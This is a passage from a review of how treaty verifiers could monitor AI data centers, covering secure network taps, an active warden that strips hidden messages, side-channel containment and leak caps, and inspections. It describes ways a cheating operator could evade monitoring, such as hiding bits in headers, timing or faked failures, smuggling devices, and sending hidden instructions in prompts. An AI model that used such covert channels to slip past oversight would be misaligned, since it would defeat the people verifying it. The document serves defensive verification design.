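Nuclear arms control has run into the same problem with much simpler electronics. Inspectors need a device to examine a secret warhead and release only a yes or no. The warhead's owner worries that the device will leak the design, while the inspectors worry that it will give a false yes. Cankaya writes that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, but have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of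 vulnerabilities in an electronic system". If that is true of a warhead detector, an AI accelerator that both sides trust is a distant prospect, because accelerators are much more complex.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study of attacks and defenses from a chip's design through its manufacture, also found that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could carry out the verification, and factories could share data in ways that protected their secrets. Ilhan and colleagues are more hopeful than Cankaya, because they think shared checks could make trust in hardware measurable, even between geopolitical competitors.

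But giving an auditor access to a factory only transfers the trust to the auditor, as Gloria Z observes. Two rival states would have to find an auditor they both trusted, and even then the auditor could show only that the known tests had found nothing.

### Trusting only one's own small devices

Cankaya concludes that researchers should give much lower priority to building complex chips for rival states to trust jointly. Each side would instead rely on its own country's devices, kept as small as possible, for simple jobs on which security depends, such as hashing data or comparing two results. Many of these devices could be FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA can hash traffic without running any software, which leaves an attacker much less to exploit.

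The other side can then check each device's output, as the prover checks the hashes from the verifier's taps. It does not need to know how a device works inside, as long as it can see all of the output.

Some jobs, such as re-running an AI model, need a fast accelerator that neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes controlling it with a small trusted device. The device gives the accelerator the recorded question but withholds the recorded answer, then compares the accelerator's answer with the recorded one. A compromised accelerator therefore can't copy the recorded answer and has to run the computation to produce a match.

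The few parts that both sides must trust, such as optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures, contain no computer logic that could hide a malicious program. If inspecting a part would destroy it, the parties could swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory at short notice.

This reduces the problem, but each side still has to secure its own chips. Before a small device can hash the data in an optical cable, a sophisticated signal processor has to turn the light into bits. Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them. As a partial solution, Cankaya suggests building each tap from several minimal devices with different supply chains and comparing their hashes, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them in compatible ways.

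### Fitting existing data centers

Cankaya also wants a system that states could install soon after signing an agreement. AI chips take years to develop and deliver, so the monitoring has to work with the chips data centers already have. Installation should take weeks or months, which rules out unproven technology and requires existing suppliers that can increase production quickly.

The equipment should also cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya thinks paying far more to avoid a catastrophe would be sensible, but expects that governments and companies would not agree to it. Petrie and Aarne similarly guess that for FlexHEG, a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. These figures are judgments about what people would accept, and do not show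 that anyone could build the equipment for that price.

The timetable is also a goal rather than a demonstrated result. Cankaya expects that engineers could build most of the system from commercial parts, but nobody has yet made one important piece, an active warden (a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic) with its logic fixed in an FPGA. Power-line filters that meet strict security standards exist, but manufacturers assemble and test them mostly by hand, in small numbers. The plan also depends on guards, cameras or sensors to protect the equipment, because nobody knows how to make unguarded hardware safe from a state.

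### Attestation as an extra layer

Attestation could still be useful if the verifier does not rely on it alone. Petrie and Aarne think TEEs could support international verification while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware. They would combine TEEs with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence agencies looking for signs of cheating. To cheat, a prover would then have to forge an attestation and make the other evidence agree with it. Aarne would link attestations from all the equipment in a data center with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. Much of this technology exists, but there are no standards precise enough for an agreement to cite.

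Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. This approach suits the covert adversary, a state that wants to avoid being caught. Cankaya accepts seals and hardware signing keys as additional protection, provided they are never the only defense.

The value of this extra layer depends on who controls the keys. American officials would learn little from an attestation that Huawei could forge for its own chips. They might learn more from attestations by NVIDIA chips in a Chinese data center, because forging those would require NVIDIA's keys or a successful attack on the chips. China would get no similar assurance about American sites, and it might not want American security hardware in its own data centers.

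Public chip designs might eventually reduce this dependence on manufacturers. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some Chromebooks already use one of these designs. Gloria Z expects that years of testing could fix many of the other weaknesses in TEEs, but considers it an open question who should create and certify the chips' keys.

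## Recording everything that enters and leaves a facility

Network traffic gives the verifier evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports from the chips at Horinger. Whatever the chips compute, instructions have to reach them and results have to leave. If guards and inspectors can rule out other routes, the instructions and results must travel over a limited number of cables, and the verifier can put a network tap on each one.

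The taps hash all the traffic, and the auditing computers later examine a random sample of it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, explains that the two jobs belong on different machines because hashing has to keep up with the cable, while the more complicated work of re-running a model can be done later. The tap only has to hash, which is simple, so it can be a very basic device. Because the taps record everything, the two sides don't have to decide in advance which traffic matters. If they change the rules, they can write new checks without replacing the taps.

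### From a request to a stored hash

Computers send data over a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains delivery information such as addresses, and a payload, which is the data itself. Suppose a customer sends a question to a model at Horinger. In the designs by Cankaya and by Cankaya and colleagues, it would leave a record as follows:

1. The question arrives encrypted. A gateway inside the site removes the encryption, and the packets pass through the recording device on their way to the servers.
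2. The device hashes the payloads in groups of packets. It can't tell which packets belong to the question, because they are mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and administrators' logins.
3. The answer returns by the same route, and the device hashes it too.
4. The hashes leave over a separate fiber. A splitter gives the prover a copy, so both sides receive the same hashes, note the time and store them. The device doesn't send timestamps of its own, because their last digits could hide a message.
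5. The prover computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match.
6. The prover stores the payloads and adds an entry to a manifest, a list of what each hash covers.

The prover needs the manifest because one hash can cover tokens from more than one answer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet contains one token, and the model writes an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover can look up in the manifest which questions and answers to give to the auditing computers.

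The prover can also give the verifier a public version of the manifest with only general labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download". The verifier could then challenge only one kind of traffic. Without labels, it would have to challenge long stretches of the record to be sure of getting complete files. The labels are only the prover's claims, but the auditing computers can check them against the traffic.

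The two sides also have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. If each packet has its own hash, a challenge requires very little re-running, but there are a huge number of hashes to store. At the other extreme, a single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean re-running a month of work.

Hashing very small groups of packets would also put the prover's secrets at risk. If a hash covered a single token in predictable packaging, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per packet or hashing many packets together, and 100 packets per hash is enough to eliminate the problem.

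Storing the payloads is expensive but affordable. For a site with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the payloads would total 1,260 petabytes a year and fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which is less than 1% of what such a site costs. They pessimistically assume that every GPU is always busy, that each token has about 200 bytes of packaging around it, and that nothing is compressed. But the price covers only the drives, for a single copy of the data.

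A hash matches only if the prover can supply exactly the same bits, in the same groups. If the prover regenerates some traffic instead of storing it, the hashes may not match, because ordinary networking software may divide the same data into packets differently each time. Cankaya refers to unpublished tests, on several connected machines, of special software that always divides the data in the same way. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab report by the engineering firm Amodo Design, lists what to hash, and how to define it reproducibly, as the most important open question.

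If traffic inside the site is encrypted, the device would hash the encrypted payloads, and the prover would store the keys and give them to the auditing computers after the sessions end. But if a trusted execution environment manages the keys, the prover may be unable to get them. Cankaya expects this to become more common as NVIDIA extends its encryption, so trusted execution environments, which make attestation possible, could also make traffic harder to audit.

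### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes an earlier version of this scheme that depended on a tap both sides trusted. This was a serious weakness, because neither side can be sure what a rival's chip does. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published the Secure Gateway Device, a design that avoids this weakness. It combines a tap with an active warden, a device that overwrites the fields and timing in which someone could hide a message, then re-sends the traffic.

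The warden is necessary because the hashes cover only the payloads. A cheating prover could hide the results of undeclared work in the headers, or in the gaps between packets, and a later audit of the payloads would miss them. Even one bit hidden in each connection, at 1,000 connections a second, would carry out about 10 megabytes a day.

Researchers at Rice University built a fast active warden, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch, but they designed it for an owner who trusts it. If two rivals used one, whichever side chose the replacement values that the warden writes into the traffic could use them to send its own messages.

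#### Random numbers that neither side controls

Some header fields have an obvious safe value. For example, the warden can set all padding to zero. Others have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. For these fields, the two sides generate random numbers together through a coin-flip protocol:

1. Each side's own device picks a random number and commits to it.
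2. Both devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1100 give 1010.

Neither side can steer the result, because each must fix its number before seeing the other's. The result is random even if only one side picked its number at random. The devices prepare these results in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. The warden uses them in order, so both sides know which one comes next and can check that the warden used it.

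The warden also keeps a table of the original values so that it can send each reply to the right connection. The table takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

#### Re-timing

The warden holds packets briefly and sends them out on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them no longer carry information. It also produces a new light signal, which removes any message hidden in the physical properties of the old one. Cankaya and colleagues use a holding time of 10 milliseconds in their calculations. A language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token, so users would hardly notice the delay.

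Even if packets leave on a fixed schedule, the prover could hide information in their order, because it controls all the outgoing connections. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose sending a fixed number of packets per connection in each time window, with the connections always in the same order. The prover could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections, which would convey much less information.

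#### Who relies on which part

The verifier's hash processor receives all the payloads, so the prover needs to be sure that the processor sends out only hashes. If the prover compared these hashes with its own, it would still miss a message hidden in their timing. The hashes therefore pass through a second re-timing device, which the prover controls. A splitter after that device lets the verifier check that the hashes came through unaltered.

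| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generators, one per side | Each side relies on its own | Both commit before either reveals |
| Active warden | Neither side has to trust it | Both compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Re-timing device for the hashes | Prover | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |
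| Optical splitters and isolators | Both | Both can inspect them |

No processor in the table has to be trusted by both sides. The two sides share only the optical parts. An isolator lets light pass in only one direction, so a party can watch a link without interfering with it.

Cankaya uses the same parts to build one-way links, also called data diodes. One would carry the verifier's challenges into the auditing environment. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a detector. The prover also monitors the fiber on both sides of the isolator to detect any light traveling the wrong way.

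If one side's device detects that the other's has misbehaved, it must be able to raise an alarm that a hostile state can't block or fake. Cankaya has not yet found a way to do this, and also leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them.

#### What could still get through

The gateway only keeps results from leaving, so an undeclared job could still run at Horinger if its results were useful inside the building or short enough to smuggle out. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block every bit is probably futile. A prover could send information by passing off deliberate interruptions as hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at a normal failure rate for 200,000 GPUs, this could carry about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too little for a model's weights but enough for a short conclusion. Much more information could be hidden in the model's answers. To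 limit that, they suggest exact replay, or a warden that adds a little noise to the model's token probabilities to mask variations caused by the hardware.

Incoming messages are a bigger gap. The warden cleans packet headers, but customers can write whatever they like in their prompts, so anyone could send hidden instructions to the machines. Cankaya and colleagues mention a warden that would reword prompts without changing their meaning, but the rewording might make the answers worse, and they leave the idea to future research.

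### Where taps can sit

A verifier could tap the links to the outside world, the links inside the facility, or both. The costs below are Cankaya's estimates.

| Location of the tap | Traffic it sees | How much it could record | Cost, as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers, scripts and administrators' commands | Everything, as hashes | Under 0.01% |
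| Storage network | Training data and weights as servers load them, and saved versions of models | Probably everything, as hashes | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Fiber links between accelerators | Tensors | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Tensors | Random samples, if the equipment makers cooperate | No estimate |

A facility's links to the outside are cheap to tap because they carry little data. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs serving a model at full capacity would produce about 385,000 tokens a second, based on speeds published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At 250 bytes per token, that is 0.77 gigabits a second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. All the answers from a site with 200,000 GPUs would come to about 600 gigabits a second, less than the 800 that a single modern link between two racks can carry.

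This traffic is also easy to interpret, unlike tensors. But if an auditor knows which computation a tensor belongs to, the tensor is very strong evidence, because it identifies that computation almost uniquely. Taps inside the facility could therefore detect hidden work directly, while it is running, and would help if the prover found a way around the outer taps.

Storing all the traffic between accelerators would be impossible, so the verifier would have to sample it at random. The prover might not be able to regenerate a sampled tensor exactly, and even a small difference would produce a completely different hash. The taps might therefore have to store the sampled tensors instead of just their hashes, so confidential data would accumulate inside them.

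Tapping the links is also physically difficult. A warden would delay the fastest links too much, so their taps would have to be passive splitters, which divert part of the light and may leave too little on some links. Copper cables can't be split passively. A tap there has to read the electrical signal and send it again, or copy the data inside a switch, and either method requires changes by the chip makers. Cankaya expects at least a year's work before manufacturing could begin. Manufacturers are increasingly connecting accelerators by copper, so more of the traffic can't be tapped passively.

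Cankaya ranks storage taps second in priority, after taps on the outside links. These taps would record which weights the servers loaded, which data they read and when they saved a new version of a model. At Horinger, this record could later help auditors find out whether the servers had loaded an unapproved model.

### Why training needs a larger perimeter

The perimeter is the boundary that data may cross only on monitored cables. Where to draw it depends on which machines need to exchange large amounts of data.

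A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a group of accelerators shares it. DeepSeek, for example, spread its model over 18 servers to write answers and over 4 to process prompts. The chips in such a group exchange tensors constantly, but they don't need to communicate with groups that serve other customers. Cankaya therefore thinks the perimeter for inference could be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators. The tensor traffic would stay inside the pod, while tokens, file transfers and management commands would pass through a tap.

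In large-scale training, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, the groups have to combine their gradients, which are their proposed changes to the weights. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the resulting traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Each group would exchange on the order of 100 gigabytes a second with the others during training, while a group of 72 GPUs serving customers would need only about one megabyte a second.

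A small experiment with two servers, each with two GPUs, showed a similar difference. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 gigabyte a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second while a model answered text prompts, a 100,000-fold difference. The gap was smaller for image generation, which peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and for a training method that synchronizes less often, which cut the total traffic of a training run by a factor of about 100.

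Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the difference between training and inference traffic for a simpler kind of monitoring, a cap on the traffic between groups of chips. In their setup, a cap of 1 megabyte a second made the training runs impractically slow but still allowed inference. A cap could help enforce a ban on large training runs, but because it only limits the amount of traffic, it couldn't show whether an approved model had written a given answer.

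To monitor training with taps, a verifier can either draw the perimeter around the entire cluster used for a training run, so that the gradients stay inside, or tap the links that carry heavy traffic between the groups. A bigger perimeter encloses more machines that could do hidden work together, and the links between groups are difficult to tap for the reasons above. Taps between pods may also miss the training entirely. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one.

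Training across several data centers is even harder to monitor. The sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data over cables that run outside any guarded building, and the verifier would need to know that none of it went to unmonitored chips. A reader of Cankaya's draft suggested monitoring every site in the run and checking that the hashes of data leaving one site match the hashes of data arriving at another. Cankaya would treat each site as having its own perimeter and have the verifier sample the links between sites, choosing links and times the prover can't predict.

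Cankaya doubts that this case will block an agreement soon, because the largest sites are becoming big enough to train a model on their own. Cankaya would still start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Until then, a state could train a forbidden model and be caught only when it tried to use the model.

### Costs, precedents and prototypes

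To allow for unexpected traffic, Cankaya based the figure of under 0.01% for outside links on 100 times the expected 600 gigabits a second. That would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, the xAI data center used for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion. The estimate excludes development, installation, guards and storage. The drives in the earlier storage estimate would cost many times more than these parts.

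The cost estimate allows for 100 times the expected traffic because nobody has published a good breakdown of what enters and leaves an AI data center. Much of the traffic has nothing to do with inference or training, even on the cable to a single server. If the real total exceeds that allowance, the cost estimate no longer holds. More importantly, the verifier wants to account for all outgoing traffic, because the operator could hide results in any traffic the verifier can't explain. Cankaya roughly estimates that hidden messages through well-protected outside links could be limited to around 100 bits a second, but this still needs testing against real traffic.

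The warden must also be reliable, because all the traffic passes through it. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs earns about $100,000 a day, and it would earn nothing while its warden was out of order. Cankaya expects that the taps can be as reliable as the network around them, especially with spare hardware built in.

Stock exchanges and armed forces already use much of this technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 FPGA-based devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly because European rules require precise records. Traders sometimes try to hide what they are doing, so the records have to withstand a legal dispute. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card that is approved for information up to the NATO SECRET level. Infodas configures the chip's circuits in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory, so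 someone who tampers with the chip beforehand can't know what it will do.

These examples show that the hardware is fast and dependable enough. They are weaker evidence that it would work between parties that distrust each other. The exchange chose and operates its own taps, and a military network can buy from a supplier its government trusts, but the gateway has to work when a rival state supplied half of the parts.

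When Cankaya and colleagues published their gateway design, they had tested it only in a software simulation. The simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. They argue that this speed is a poor guide to what the design could achieve, since NetWarden has handled 100 gigabits a second and Google processes 37 gigabits a second of internet traffic on one ordinary server. Judging by their parts list, hashing would not be the bottleneck either, because twelve copies of a published hashing circuit could handle about 410 gigabits a second and would fill only 13% of a $4,000 FPGA. But nobody has combined these parts into a gateway and let specialists attack it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration, with one AI server, one gateway and one auditing server, to take a few engineers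 a few months.

Others have begun to build parts of the system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and Amodo Design have made prototypes with physical taps. In an earlier technical note, Amodo compared kinds of taps by signal strength, reliability and delay. For its newer lab report on hashing, Amodo sent traffic from one server to another over a 400-gigabit link, and the second server hashed the packets as they arrived.

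Two of the three kinds of hash function kept up with nearly the full speed of the link when packets were 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum, but none did when packets were 512 bytes or less. Streamed answers come in packets of about 200 bytes, a size at which the server was too slow. This may not matter on outside links, where a pod needs less than 1 gigabit a second, but it would matter on a busy link that combined the traffic of many pods.

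The two functions that kept up are also poorly suited to the gateway. Both use a secret key, which the prover would need to recompute the verifier's hashes, but neither is designed to stop someone who has the key from finding two records with the same hash. The third function, BLAKE3, works without a secret key, but it reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

Amodo Design also tried a cheaper option, a network card with its own processor, but it reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Using a full server for every link would be impractical in a facility with 10,000 or more links to monitor. The firm concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, and it intends to build an FPGA prototype next.

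## Physical containment: what walls, guards and inspections must do

The hashes cover only what passes through the tapped cables. If a machine at Horinger sent its results out by radio, or an employee carried them out in a pocket, the record would still match everything the prover declared, and re-running the declared work would turn up nothing wrong. Traffic recording therefore depends on no significant amount of information crossing the perimeter except through monitored cables.

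Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their whole gateway design depends on this premise, but they leave isolating the machines as a separate problem. They name radio emissions, signals on power lines and heat as possible routes around the gateway. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also assumes that the machines can communicate only through the verifier's recording device.

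Cankaya's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (MIRI, 2026) addresses the missing piece. It is a three-week survey of published research. The containment plan in Cankaya's system overview draws on it, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

Security engineers usually protect a building's owner from outsiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, proposes purpose-built sites that would protect AI models from the most capable foreign states, with one-way links, fixed software and restricted physical access. The operator of such a site wants these protections to work, but under a treaty the operator may try to defeat them, and it owns the building, hires the staff and buys the servers. Cankaya and colleagues compare the problem to an insider threat.

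IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that today's AI hardware probably has poor defenses against attackers who read secrets from its emissions, and that independent researchers have difficulty studying the hardware because its designs are secret.

### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

Nobody could inspect everything in a data center all the time. Cankaya divides the work like this:

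| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Who enters and leaves, and which devices they handle; the cabling of the taps and sensors; radio and sound from the servers; the site's outer boundary |
| Random inspection | Optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures; whether the sensors work as specified; who made each device; any tamper-evident seals |
| Permanent distrust | Any chip that the relying party's own country did not make and assemble; any software that is neither domestic nor simple enough to prove correct |

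The inspectors' job is manageable because of the last row. Each side distrusts the other's chips whatever an inspection finds, so inspectors don't have to search them for backdoors. They only have to confirm that the right devices are in the right places and wired as agreed. Cankaya presents this division as a set of assertions, based on research and conversations with security experts.

The prover could worry about the sensors, because equipment that can detect a hidden transmitter might also pick up stray signals that carry secrets. Cankaya would let the sensors send the verifier nothing except an alarm when they detect a violation. Both sides would check that the sensors work as specified.

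The prover can protect itself against spies among the inspectors by insisting on mixed inspection teams. The verifier also has to worry that a guard may be working for the prover. MIRI suggests multinational guards and unannounced inspections.

Nuclear inspectors have long done this kind of work. Ansari describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared material with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes another nuclear tool that combines video cameras with laser scanners to detect any movement around guarded items. The paper suggests something similar for AI chips, but rates remote checks as weaker than in-person visits. A laser scanner would detect someone moving a server, but it would not detect signals sent by the server.

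Some physical checks could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes sending inspectors to count the chips in a data center and set up cameras, and argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But these visits are mainly meant to ensure that the chips stay in place, which is much easier than keeping information from leaving.

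Ansari likewise classifies physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't be continuous. Containment requires more than periodic visits. It is closer to the top level of an auditing framework that Ansari cites. That level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. According to the framework, nobody can yet do this, for both technical and organizational reasons.

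### Capping the leak

A verifier could try to stop every bit from escaping, or it could accept a small leak and limit its size. Cankaya and colleagues consider stopping every bit futile because the attacker has the advantage on very slow channels. MIRI's survey therefore sets the goal of capping leaks at a few kilobits (thousands of bits) per second, which would allow much cheaper defenses.

To illustrate what such a cap could achieve, the survey considers a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. If each weight takes one byte, or 8 bits, the model contains 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it would take

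560,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds,

or about three and a half years. Secretly training a large model across separate groups of chips would be harder still. The traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for each group in training DeepSeek-R1 is 160 million times the cap. The survey concedes that a cheater could manage with much less traffic than normal training uses, at a moderate cost in the quality of the model.

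The cap gives much less protection against leaks of text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 18 bits, so 5 kilobits per second could carry about 280 tokens a second, or 24 million a day. A site with 200,000 GPUs can generate more than a million times as much, but 24 million tokens would be enough for a substantial influence campaign of over 200,000 short social media posts. Cankaya and colleagues think defending against hidden work with such a small output requires other evidence about what the chips are doing.

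The effect of the cap also depends on whether it applies to the whole site or to each part of it. In the survey's example defense, the perimeter surrounds eight racks of 72 GPUs each. A site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 350 such units. If every unit leaked 5 kilobits per second, the total would be about 1.7 megabits per second, and the prover could send out the 70-billion-parameter model in less than four days. But a prover who used hidden devices to do this would need one in every unit, so inspectors would have a chance of finding one wherever they looked.

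### How shielding, noise and sensors lower the cap

The limit on a hidden signal comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result in information theory:

*C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)*

Here C is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information, in bits per second. B is the width of the range of frequencies the signal uses, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A channel can therefore carry more information if the signal uses a wider range of frequencies or is stronger relative to the noise.

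If a signal uses a frequency band one million hertz wide and is as strong as the noise, the channel can carry at most a million bits per second, because log₂(1 + 1) is 1. If the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 14,000 bits per second.

This limit holds whatever technique an attacker uses, so it is useful against a state whose abilities outsiders don't know. MIRI's survey aims to assume little about such an attacker except that it must obey the laws of physics.

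The survey then breaks the signal-to-noise ratio into parts that a verifier can influence:

*S/N ≤ (strongest signal that would go undetected × share that gets through the shielding) ÷ added noise*

Sensors and inspections force the prover to use weaker signals, metal enclosures and filters reduce the share of the signal that gets through, and noise generators add background noise. These effects multiply. If the sensors force the prover to send a signal 100 times weaker, the shielding weakens it another 1,000 times, and the noise is 10 times stronger, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of a million.

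To limit leakage over a radio band one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency standard weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold over a wide range of frequencies. But AI racks need large openings for air, power and fiber, which would make that standard difficult to meet. The survey instead proposes cheaper sheet-metal enclosures, with bends in the ducts and added noise to compensate for the weaker shielding.

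The noise could also hide the prover's signal from the verifier's sensors. The survey gives two solutions, both of which rely on the verifier controlling the noise. The verifier knows exactly what noise it is sending, so its sensors can subtract it. Alternatively, the verifier can pause the noise briefly, at times the prover can't predict, and take sensor readings during the pauses. Engineers have demonstrated the subtraction on ordinary radios. Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration for data centers as an open task and thinks it would be easy for electrical engineers.

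The survey sorts the possible channels into a small number of kinds:

- radio waves and light, including light in hidden optical fibers
- sound, whether it travels through air, solid structures or cooling water
- electrical signals in power lines, metal pipes or cooling water
- devices that people carry in or out, or hide in the equipment

The list leaves out heat and magnetism because they work only at low frequencies, so their bandwidth (B) is small and the formula already limits how much data they can carry. Cankaya considers it a strong claim that such a list can cover every physically possible channel, and asks for criticism of that claim.

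Many of the proposed defenses are simple. Gaps between racks and vibration-damping mounts block sound traveling through solid structures. Cooling water can fall through open air inside a transparent tank, which breaks the column of water that would otherwise carry sound. Power lines are harder to secure, because a filter has to let the supply current through and so can't block every frequency. The survey proposes covering the remaining frequencies with noise. For fiber links, the verifier's equipment could re-send the light at the boundary, as the gateway does.

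The formula doesn't account for smuggled devices. The 70 gigabytes in the example would take three and a half years to leak through the capped channel, but they would fit on a memory card. The verifier's only defenses against smuggling are guards, searches and inspections.

The survey also proposes keeping the exact sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that the prover could never be sure how weak a signal must be to go unnoticed. This conflicts with Cankaya's requirement that both sides check the sensors against their specifications. A prover that doesn't know what a sensor can detect also can't be sure which of its secrets the sensor might reveal.

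### What inspectors could find

In the lightest inspection that MIRI describes, inspectors look at the equipment and measure it from outside, for example by placing a transmitter inside an enclosure and checking how much of its signal escapes. They could inspect most of a site's pods this way. To make tampering easy to see, the verifier could embed its own electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and record the particles' random pattern. This would reveal tampering done after manufacture, but not during it.

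Opening a server takes it out of service for a while, but it can reveal an undeclared hard drive or other device. X-rays can show whether a part differs from a known good one, a method that electronics buyers already use to catch counterfeits. The most thorough option is for inspectors to take the hardware apart and destroy it. If they can remove it to their own laboratory, they have practically unlimited time to search. They can't remove the walls and floors, and according to the survey, building structures are harder to verify than standard, portable parts.

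Cankaya is unsure whether inspectors would have the advantage over a state that had hidden a device inside an ordinary-looking component at the factory. Cankaya's intuition is that a full teardown by a capable agency would do much to deter the attempt, but no experiment supports this. The prover would have to guess what the laboratory might miss, and that uncertainty may deter a covert adversary.

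The formula for random sampling applies to hardware as well as records, provided that an inspection always finds a hidden device if there is one. But this sampling is expensive if inspection destroys the hardware. The survey assumes that a rack costs $4 million and that inspectors might take ten racks apart at a time. If one rack in a hundred contained a hidden device, inspecting ten would give about a 10% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance at a site with 200,000 GPUs, inspectors would have to destroy more than 280 racks, worth over $1 billion.

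Inspectors could reduce the cost by choosing parts instead of whole racks. Some of the most likely hiding places are in components that are cheap to replace, according to the survey. Inspectors could also repeat small inspections over several years, as long as the prover couldn't predict which racks they would choose.

### Different limits for the halls and the auditing environment

In the prover's halls, the verifier wants to stop the prover from communicating secretly with its own machines. A small leak there may allow some cheating, but it doesn't reveal any of the prover's secrets.

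The situation is reversed in the auditing environment, where the verifier's devices work on the prover's weights, training data and customers' conversations, and the prover wants to stop them from communicating with the verifier. Cankaya therefore worries about leaks of even a few bits, since a single bit can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about a secret. The prover may also have to supply encryption keys, typically 256 bits long, so that the auditing computers can read recorded traffic. A leak of 5 kilobits per second, which might be tolerable in the halls, could transmit a key in about a twentieth of a second.

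The auditing environment is much easier to guard because it is small. Cankaya estimates that it could fit in as few as three racks, compared with about 2,800 racks for 200,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. The two sides could take precautions with three racks that would be impractical across a whole data center.

Governments already have standards for secure rooms and for equipment that must not give off readable signals. These standards are written for a defender guarding secrets inside a room against an openly hostile attacker, and they allow almost no leakage. The prover's needs in the auditing environment are fairly similar, except that some of the equipment inside the room belongs to the other side.

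These standards suit the data halls poorly. The verifier can accept a small leak there, but it needs equipment for thousands of racks soon after the two sides sign an agreement. Cankaya considers secure rooms of this quality inadequate for mass deployment. Designing a "good enough" alternative that factories could produce quickly remains an open problem.

Cankaya would prefer an auditing environment inside each monitored facility, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. But every additional environment is another place where secrets could escape. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but the prover would then have to send its data to them. Cankaya leaves this choice open, along with how to power the environment and who should control the equipment that feeds data into it.

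*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two physical arrangements for re-running the work. The prover could re-run it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could re-run it inside an enclosure that the prover controls. In the second arrangement, the prover, whose secrets are at risk, decides what leaves the enclosure.

### Costs and tests

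MIRI's survey estimates that the parts for containing eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. It bases its claim that containment could cost less than 1% of the cluster on this estimate, which assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide. The range is wide mainly because Cankaya could not establish the bulk price of power filters, which may be the largest expense.

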